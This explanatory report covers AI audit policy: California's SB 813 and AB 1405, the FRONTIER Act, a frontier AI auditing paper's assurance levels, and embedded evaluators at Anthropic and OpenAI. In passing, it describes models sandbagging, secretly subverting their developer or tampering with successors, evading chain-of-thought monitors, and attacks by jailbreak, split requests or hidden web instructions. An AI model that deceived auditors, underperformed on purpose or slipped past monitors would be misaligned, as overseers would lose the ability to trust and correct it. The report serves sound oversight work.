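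The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) set out the case against the liability shield. It described a company that buys a certified system for self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and puts the vehicles on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the pedestrian's family could hold neither the company nor the developer liable. At most, the certifier would lose its designation. Companies might also avoid looking for dangers, because knowing about them could make the harm look intentional.

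The committee also thought that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself, and estimated that only a handful of organisations, including Fathom, would qualify. This shows why the bill needed stronger rules on conflicts of interest than a requirement that applicants audit themselves, though it doesn't show that Fathom's proposal was bad.

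The Consumer Attorneys of California added that the protection was unnecessary because a court deciding whether a company was careful enough can already consider whether it followed a good standard. They also argued that injured people should not lose their rights because a company followed an inadequate standard.

In April 2025, McNerney replaced the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but an injured person could overturn the assumption with evidence. The Attorney General would also have to write conflict-of-interest rules. The committee approved the bill 10–0.

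By January 2026, the bill had also dropped the presumption. It called the certifiers independent verification organizations, or IVOs, and a new state commission would designate them. Fathom compared the plan to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The comparison is imperfect because that board writes accounting rules and auditors check companies' accounts, whereas an IVO would have both written standards and certified models against them. TechNet complained that the scheme lacked clear incentives. The complaint was reasonable, because a certificate no longer gave a developer any special protection in court, although it might still have impressed customers.

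In June 2026, McNerney moved the job of writing standards to the seven-member commission. It would set one standard for complying with state law and a stricter one for companies that wanted to show they went well beyond it. IVOs would specialise in the stricter standard.

By then, California's legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to make AI audits compulsory. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI transparency law, would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the version that passed did not. Legislators also dropped similar requirements from bills on chatbots and AI in healthcare. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the likely reason was one that business groups had given in a letter, that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no adequate standards.

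This objection is somewhat circular. Few firms will invest in AI auditing until somebody has to buy audits, and legislators hesitate to require audits until there are firms to perform them. A law that defines a qualified auditor without requiring anyone to hire one can slowly break this cycle.

That is roughly what California enacted. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official digests of each version, shows that legislators dropped the commission and its two standards before the final votes. The digests give no reason, but the Chamber of Commerce's criticism of the commission may have contributed. The Assembly committee had suggested responding to that criticism by relying more on an existing agency or on working groups, and the final law uses both. The Assembly passed the bill 67–6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September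 2026.

### What the signed law does

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, employs people with enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for instance because of a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

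An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable verdict but does not stop a company from hiring a more lenient IVO the following year.

The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also consult, "as appropriate", a longer list of parties that includes consumer, labour and civil society organisations, but the law does not guarantee these parties a place in the working groups.

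Nobody has to use an IVO. The law expressly provides that an audit is not a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. McNerney's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, also calls the framework voluntary. If an AI system harms someone, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do something close to this.

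The law may still help customers, who will be able to tell an auditor that has met public criteria from one that merely calls itself independent. How useful this is depends on the criteria, which the agency has not yet written. IVOs will have to report each year on their methods and on relevant changes to their funding, but the law does not require those reports to include findings about particular models.

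### What is mandatory and what is voluntary

The table lists the main measures and the dates that matter for each.

| Measure | Status and dates | What it provides | Must developers have an outside check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | State designation of IVOs | No |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | A register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct | No, but auditors must register for certain audits |
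| Illinois SB 315 | Passed the legislature in May 2026 and since enacted | Annual audits of large frontier developers | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks | Its main duty is disclosure |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Only developers that sign, which is voluntary |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No, the accord is not legally enforceable |
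| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee on 17 September | Annual audits, and IVOs for the largest developers | It would require them if Congress passed it |

From 2029, California's AB 1405 will require anyone who sells or performs a "covered" audit in the state to register with the state first, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer followed the safety framework that SB 53 requires would probably count, but a test of whether a model can design a pathogen might not.

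A registered auditor may not assess its own work or have a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Its report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. Describing these gaps would make it harder to pass off a superficial audit as a thorough one. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, so the public might not see it.

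An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of finishing an audit of it. The final version only forbids individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. Auditors who hope to work for an AI company the following year may still be reluctant to displease it. But few people have the right skills, and a long ban might discourage them from becoming auditors.

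Illinois went further than California with SB 315, which requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, auditors may see all the material they reasonably need, and their reports must describe important departures from the law and assess the developer's internal controls. State officials may read the full reports, and the public gets high-level summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

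An audit of this kind shows whether a developer has done what the law and its own safety framework require. It doesn't necessarily show that the framework is good enough, so a developer that promises little could pass by keeping its promises. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by a Fathom author, makes a similar distinction by comparing the work of an IVO to a crash test, which measures how a car performs regardless of what the manufacturer promised.

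New York's RAISE Act is mainly about transparency. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) gives its starting date. Developers that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) are expected to have qualified outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exemption is another result of the shortage of auditors.

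Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the agreement was voluntary. It covers an external auditor, internal controls and a committee of each company's board. A company that ignored the accord would risk embarrassment, but courts could not force it to comply.

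### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill from US representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require both kinds of audit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the duties would grow with a company's size. A "large" frontier developer, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over the past three years, would need an annual audit of its compliance with its own safety framework. A "very large" one, with revenues above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also need a licensed IVO to continuously assess whether the framework and its safeguards are adequate.

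Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each was. This could allow a good deal of risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected cost is:

0.0001 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $100,000,000

A commercially successful model could easily bring benefits worth more than $100 million, so on this simple reading it would pass. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, which is not something safety auditors usually do. A fixed limit on risk would be easier to apply, but it would ignore the benefits of a model that saved many lives.

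If an IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days. Renewal would require a fresh finding. Fathom (2026) welcomes the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill the most promising proposal so far, partly because it leaves technical standards out of the statute. Some in the industry objected to the audits in an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

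The bill would also stop states from passing laws that impose their own new duties on frontier developers in areas such as third-party audits. Trahan's office cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as examples of such laws. Companies would have one set of rules instead of several, but Illinois' annual audits could be replaced by federal ones that do not exist yet. Large developers would have up to a year after enactment to arrange their first compliance audits.

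The bill had not had a hearing as of mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped for one in November and said a combined package might be ready for a full House vote in December.

### Who would oversee the auditors?

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license IVOs. An IVO would lose its licence for reasons such as a misleading application or obsolete methods. The same would happen if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act.

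This gives the IVO a strong reason to report bad news. It might also lead a cautious IVO to recommend every conceivable remedy to protect its licence, and developers would have trouble telling which recommendations mattered. The Under Secretary would have to judge whether a remedy was adequate, so the office would need its own experts. The bill allows for panels of outside experts to advise on licences.

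Manheim and colleagues propose a standing audit standards board, which would develop and update methods for AI audits. They think that publishing standards without such a board could do harm, because organisations would produce many inconsistent standards that companies could ignore. If the board only wrote standards, someone else would still have to check whether auditors followed them.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator of company auditors, in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets standards for their work, inspects samples of their audits and can punish the firms. A similar body for AI could discover that an auditor was too lenient before an accident revealed it. Its inspectors would need access to the confidential evidence behind each audit, and there may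 not be enough qualified people to do both the audits and the inspections.

California will oversee its registered auditors less closely. The state can investigate complaints about an auditor and remove it from the register, but AB 1405 does not set up routine inspections. Complaints about accountants will go to the state's accountancy board, which has long experience with the profession but much less with AI. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gives the state's estimate that an earlier, simpler version of the scheme would have cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. Regular inspections would add to that cost.

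Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for the industry. An industry body can usually recruit experts and revise its standards faster than a government agency, because it can borrow staff from the companies and doesn't have to follow rulemaking procedures. But it is the easiest kind of overseer for companies to capture. If companies appointed its members and paid for its work, they could keep the standards low without breaking any rule. The danger would be smaller if outsiders held most of the votes, the companies had to pay a fixed levy, and a government agency could reject the standards and inspect the audits.

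Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026, which the Assembly committee quotes, combine several of these ideas. Anthropic calls for published standards for evaluators and suggests that the government explore licensing evaluators. It also suggests paying them from public money or a common fund, so that none depends on the company it is judging. In 2024, Anthropic said that it was not yet obvious what kind of testing regime would work and that the way to learn was to build a prototype. It now wants outside evaluation to become compulsory within six months of a law's enactment, which would leave an overseer very little time to decide who is qualified to evaluate.

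## How does an audit of a frontier AI developer work?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a procedure for auditing frontier AI developers. Outside auditors would use confidential company information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

The lead author, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024, and then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a non-profit think tank that wants to make audits of frontier AI "effective and universal". Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) sums up the idea as stopping AI companies from grading their own homework.

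AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, some of whose staff helped write the paper, and employees of AI companies. Other authors are evaluators who would do such audits. They know the work well but would also gain if audits became compulsory.

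According to the paper, frontier AI auditing in this full sense did not yet exist in January 2026. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first audits at the lowest of its four levels.

### Agreeing on the scope

The developer and the auditor first agree on a contract that lists the claims, systems and risks the audit will cover. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Few organisations have experts in all of these, so a lead auditor can hire specialists but remains responsible for the whole audit.

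The contract also sets the standards the auditor will judge the company against. A developer that promises little can easily keep its promises, so the paper recommends that auditors also apply laws and industry best practice. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised a June 2026 draft of the federal audit bill for also having auditors recommend changes when a company's measures are inadequate.

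Ideally, the auditor writes down the tests and the pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can change the pass marks afterwards. The auditor should still be free to choose the methods and to widen the inquiry if something suspicious turns up. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

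### Getting access

With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its chain of thought, the probabilities it gave to different words, or some of its activations. White-box access covers the architecture, the weights and all the activations.

Much of the evidence about a company lies outside its models. An auditor may need training data, source code, incident reports, meeting minutes, and records of how the company used its computing power. The auditor also needs a version of the model without its safeguards.

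Companies have good reason to guard this material, and can do so by giving auditors monitored laptops, having them work at the company's offices, or dividing the secrets among several auditors. Auditors also need to protect their tests. If the developer can watch the tests or train on the questions, its next model may do well because its training included the answers. To detect this, auditors can plant distinctive strings of text, known as canaries, among the questions. A later model that reproduces one was probably trained on the test.

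Practical problems can also spoil an audit. Developers have updated a model halfway through an outside test or, when demand was high, switched testers to a weaker version without telling them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

### Checking the tests and the records

The auditor reruns a sample of the developer's tests to see whether they give the published results. Suppose that a developer ran 40 tests and misreported four of them. If the auditor picks ten at random, the chance of missing all four is:

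(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

The auditor therefore has about a 70% chance of finding at least one misreported test. If only one test was misreported, the chance falls to 25%. The auditor has to choose the sample, since a developer that chose it could leave out the misreported tests.

Rerunning the developer's tests can't reveal dangers that the developer never tested for, so the auditor also runs new tests. These include attacks on the safeguards and checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The auditor should also confirm that the model under test is the one customers use, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' outputs.

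The auditor then reads the records of how the company made decisions, such as release checklists and logs of concerns that staff raised with managers. These can show whether the people who approved a release had seen the test results. The auditor also interviews staff in safety, security, policy and product teams to find out whether people follow the written procedure. For example, an engineer may mention that somebody filled in a checklist after the release.

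Interviews are much less useful if staff are afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One of them said colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an auditor would want to know whether other employees had become more cautious.

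### Corrections and publication

Before the report is final, the company can correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to the conclusions. This makes the report more accurate, but it also lets the company lobby for a more favorable verdict. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording the company's objections and the auditor's replies, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration.

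The company's board and senior executives, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. Other employees and government bodies might get a lightly redacted version, while the public gets a summary of the scope, the level of confidence and the conclusions. The auditor confirms that the summary is fair. METR had a similar role in Anthropic's pilot report. It read unredacted material and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

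### When a finding expires

Auditors should state the conditions each finding depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers use the model. If one of these conditions changes significantly, the finding lapses or goes back for review.

Some parts of a company change faster than others, so auditors need to check them more often. The paper suggests a thorough review of governance and security once or twice a year, with extra reviews after events such as a major training run, a release or a serious incident. A model's everyday behaviour and settings can change at any time, so they need continuous monitoring by software that alerts the auditor to changes.

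An early tool called stampr-AI looks for changes in the statistical fingerprint of a model's public outputs. Researchers know much less about whether outsiders could detect other changes, such as new hidden instructions or a different filter. They also haven't agreed on how large a change should invalidate a finding. If the threshold is too low, routine updates will repeatedly invalidate findings, and if it is too high, customers may rely on findings that no longer apply.

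### Right about a part, wrong about the company

An auditor can describe one system accurately and still give readers the wrong idea of the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

An audit can mislead if it examines only the developer's best-behaved system. A developer may run many versions of a model, including internal research versions and special versions for particular customers. Anthropic, for example, left filters off its human-feedback platforms. An auditor who tested only the public product could have truthfully reported that its filters worked.

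An audit's findings can go out of date when the developer changes how a model is deployed, even if the model itself stays the same. For example, suppose an auditor tests a coding assistant that has no internet connection. If the developer gives it a web browser a month later, attackers can hide instructions for it in web pages, a risk the audit didn't cover.

**Safe parts can combine unsafely.** Suppose one AI agent can read a customer's private files but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read the files. Neither can leak the files alone, but they can if the developer lets them work together. Users can create the same problem by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and sending them from several accounts. Researchers have demonstrated this method, and attackers have since used it.

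A developer may have excellent filters and account checks on its public service but protect the model's weights poorly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters. At least two frontier developers have had AI research stolen.

The paper recommends that auditors avoid these errors by examining the whole company, including its computing hardware and governance. For instance, unexplained use of a data centre might mean that the company has trained a model it did not mention. Brundage also argued for audits of organisations instead of single models in a Lawfare interview, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

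A wider audit is harder to do precisely. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, a co-author of the paper, said that moving from a single model to a whole system, and then to several agents, adds many more sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. Auditors may have to choose between a precise answer about one model and a rougher answer about the risk people care about.

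### The four assurance levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Each level includes the access provided at the levels before it. The dates are the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Can it detect error or deceit? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Mostly black-box, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests, limited attacks, interviews with key staff | Glaring errors, but not deceit | Possible already |
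| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box; samples of logs, decision records, past incidents | Rerunning the company's tests, extensive attacks, interviews across departments | Negligence and selective reporting, but not sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box; authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Most errors and most concealment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
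| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of hardware and software; physical sites | Unannounced inspections, several independent teams, hardware checks | Even determined deceit, such as small hidden training runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The estimates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think governments might eventually need AAL-4 to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

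A high assurance level does not mean that a company is safe. An auditor could spend years inside a company and conclude, at AAL-3, that its safeguards were terrible. A customer therefore needs to know both the auditor's conclusion and the level.

### Checking one claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims, "Our safeguards block assistance with biological weapons." At AAL-1, the auditor gets access to several versions of the model for about three weeks and can turn the filters on and off. The developer also provides an overview of its safeguards, a list of key staff and signed statements about its practices.

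With the filters off, biologists on the audit team ask the model for dangerous help. If it cannot provide any, the filters have little to block. If it can, the team turns the filters on and tries to get the same help with jailbreaks. An honest conclusion might be, "In three weeks of testing, we found no reliable way to get this help past the filters." A better-resourced attacker might still find one, and the auditor has mostly relied on the company's word about where the filters are running. The developer would therefore be safety-washing if it advertised that an independent audit had proved its claim.

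At AAL-2, the auditor has months and can see logs, records of past incidents and the full safety case. The auditor reruns some of the developer's filter tests and attacks the safeguards much harder. It also checks that the filters it tested are the ones in use, and asks the staff who run different platforms whether anyone can switch the filters off.

This audit might have caught a gap like Anthropic's, since an auditor who asked for the affected platform's filter logs would have found them missing. But an auditor who picks five of a company's 20 platforms at random has only a 25% chance of including the faulty one. Starting with the platforms with the most users or the weakest controls would probably improve the odds.

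The auditor also needs ordinary accounts that the company does not know belong to the auditor. A developer may say it bans people who spread a dangerous project over many conversations or accounts. An auditor using a special account with generous limits could not test this claim properly, because the company might treat that account differently.

A fair conclusion at AAL-2 might be, "We reproduced the company's main results and confirmed that the filters were running on the platforms we sampled." This is much better evidence than the AAL-1 finding, but it would not rule out a faulty platform outside the sample or managers who had forged the records.

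### What stands in the way of higher levels

An auditor can't rule out deceit without knowing that nothing important is missing, which is very hard to prove. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Rewards for whistleblowers and detailed records of how a company uses its computing power might help.

To settle whether a safety claim is true, auditors often need the evidence a company most needs to protect. A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof partly solves this by letting a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but it still needs too much computing power for practical use on frontier models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have instead tried secure hardware that protects both the model and the tests, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. In *23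 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues still include verification between parties that distrust each other in their list of technologies the US should develop faster.

There are also too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialist organisations that assess frontier AI safety. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who could evaluate these systems work for the companies that build them. The companies also keep hiring outside experts, such as Dean Ball, a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing* who joined OpenAI in June 2026 (Hashim, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*).

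The paper suggests training academics to do some of the work and letting people who recently left AI companies help with narrow technical questions. Lead auditors would not be allowed to own shares in the company under audit. These measures would enlarge the pool of auditors, though hiring former employees could make an audit look less independent.

Auditors also lack detailed standards for what counts as enough evidence. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether California should define an adequate AI audit (Jefferson Public Radio, *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) argues that the framework exists but lacks the right content. Brown writes for BABL AI, an audit firm with an interest in the answer, but the assurance levels do leave this gap. They specify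 how closely an auditor should look and give much less detail on what should count as a pass.

Cost is probably a smaller obstacle for the largest developers. The authors estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the threshold in Illinois' law. Auditors may worry more about being sued, because a small non-profit could not easily afford a court case against a large developer over an unfavourable report.

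### Would audits become box-ticking?

Once companies know what auditors check, they can satisfy the checklist while neglecting the dangers it is meant to address. An auditor might confirm that a company attacked its own safeguards before a release, without asking whether the attackers were skilled. A fixed checklist also goes out of date quickly.

Brundage and colleagues argue that the goals of an audit should stay fixed while the methods change. They want auditors to use judgement and to attack systems creatively, as security testers do when they break into a company's network with its permission. An independent overseer would inspect the auditors' work. Researchers could also give two auditors the same evidence and measure how often they reach the same conclusion.

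Giving auditors more freedom is sensible, but it depends heavily on having an overseer to inspect them. The paper acknowledges that if the rules are too flexible, companies can shop around for a lenient auditor. Without an overseer, the added freedom could make audits worse.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects more broadly that outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools to back them up (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). Brundage and colleagues largely agree, saying that auditing does not replace regulation and that companies need strong incentives to meet the standards. The auditors they propose would recommend remedies, but someone else would have to make the company adopt them.

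A paper that Bogen co-wrote in September 2026 also warns of "regulatory moats", which are rules that protect established companies from new competitors. A $1 million audit could be a serious burden for a small developer, and AAL-1 would reduce the cost without removing it. The same paper notes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. *Frontier AI Auditing* covers more than catastrophes, but it includes biased outputs only when they risk large-scale harm. An auditor who followed it might therefore ignore bias that affected only a few hundred job applicants.

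## What can evaluators working inside the companies see and publish?

The auditors Brundage and colleagues envision need confidential evidence, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let a few outsiders work inside the companies, where that evidence is held. These embedded evaluators can have nearly as much access as an employee. What the public learns from them depends on the terms each company has agreed to, which differ greatly.

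Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees. Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. By then the company may already have been using it internally for some time, and a misaligned model could do serious harm there, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Seven weeks after publishing the paper, Apollo accepted less access from OpenAI than the paper had called for.

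### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. He wanted every frontier developer to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that each company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models were aligned. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same.

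Outside evaluators had been working under much tighter terms. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post describing the results. Later that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher into OpenAI for three weeks to test how it monitors its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could read internal code and talk to some technical staff, but were escorted on site and kept their OpenAI devices on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

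Google, Meta and xAI agreed to independent evaluations when they signed the White House Accord later in September, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes. Google and Meta had already taken part in one, a pilot exercise with Anthropic and OpenAI that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Each of the four companies gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.

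### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluator, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access, and METR is the only one so far.

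In October, six METR employees received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when they really matter.

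All three exceptions have ordinary justifications, but any of them could keep METR from seeing something important. Some architectures might let a model reason more without writing it down, which would make chain-of-thought monitoring less reliable. If Anthropic's lawyers led the investigation of an incident, much of the record could become privileged. METR would also have trouble checking a claim about how customers misuse a model without seeing what they asked it to do. METR's access falls a little short of strict white-box access, which includes the architecture.

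METR has unusually broad freedom to publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that METR may publicly judge whether the redactions were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they cover.

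METR appears to have won these terms by bargaining. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about any redactions and limits on their access.

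Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists four things that evaluators need: expertise, independence, enough access and the freedom to publish. Evaluators in its lowest tier lack the last of these, since Anthropic can stop them from publishing. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners. Another is the size of the team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably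 right that they will miss things, but they may still deter concealment, because they can look almost anywhere and staff can't predict which records they will read.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. It is dividing the work among four organisations, each with its own task and terms.

Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims that Apollo will check: training did not reward models for subversion, demanding tests do not provoke it, no model has attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind an attempt. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing selected models and saved versions from training, along with training data, test results and records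 of suspicious behaviour. Apollo will publish two reports.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful attempts). METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors but have not yet settled its scope.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, starting in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. They can request more access during the review, but OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee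 of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

The table compares these pilots with the embedded arrangements at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Length | Staff | Models and records | Contact with employees | Scope | Control of publication | Who pays |
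|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Pledged as ongoing | 6 | Similar to the company's risk assessors, with three exceptions | Staff may share as with a colleague | Broad: risks, incidents and practices | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Five-year investment plan | Unclear | Employee-like access planned, but more limited so far | Direct conversations planned | Tests of models, alignment and safeguards; details unsettled | More restrictive than METR's terms | Anthropic |
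| Apollo at OpenAI | 4 months | 6 | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | Approved staff; OpenAI must know before others talk in substance | Four agreed claims | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI provides computing power; any fee is unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Saved models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Unclear | METR sets priorities within the agreed run | OpenAI redacts confidential information | METR takes no money from AI companies |
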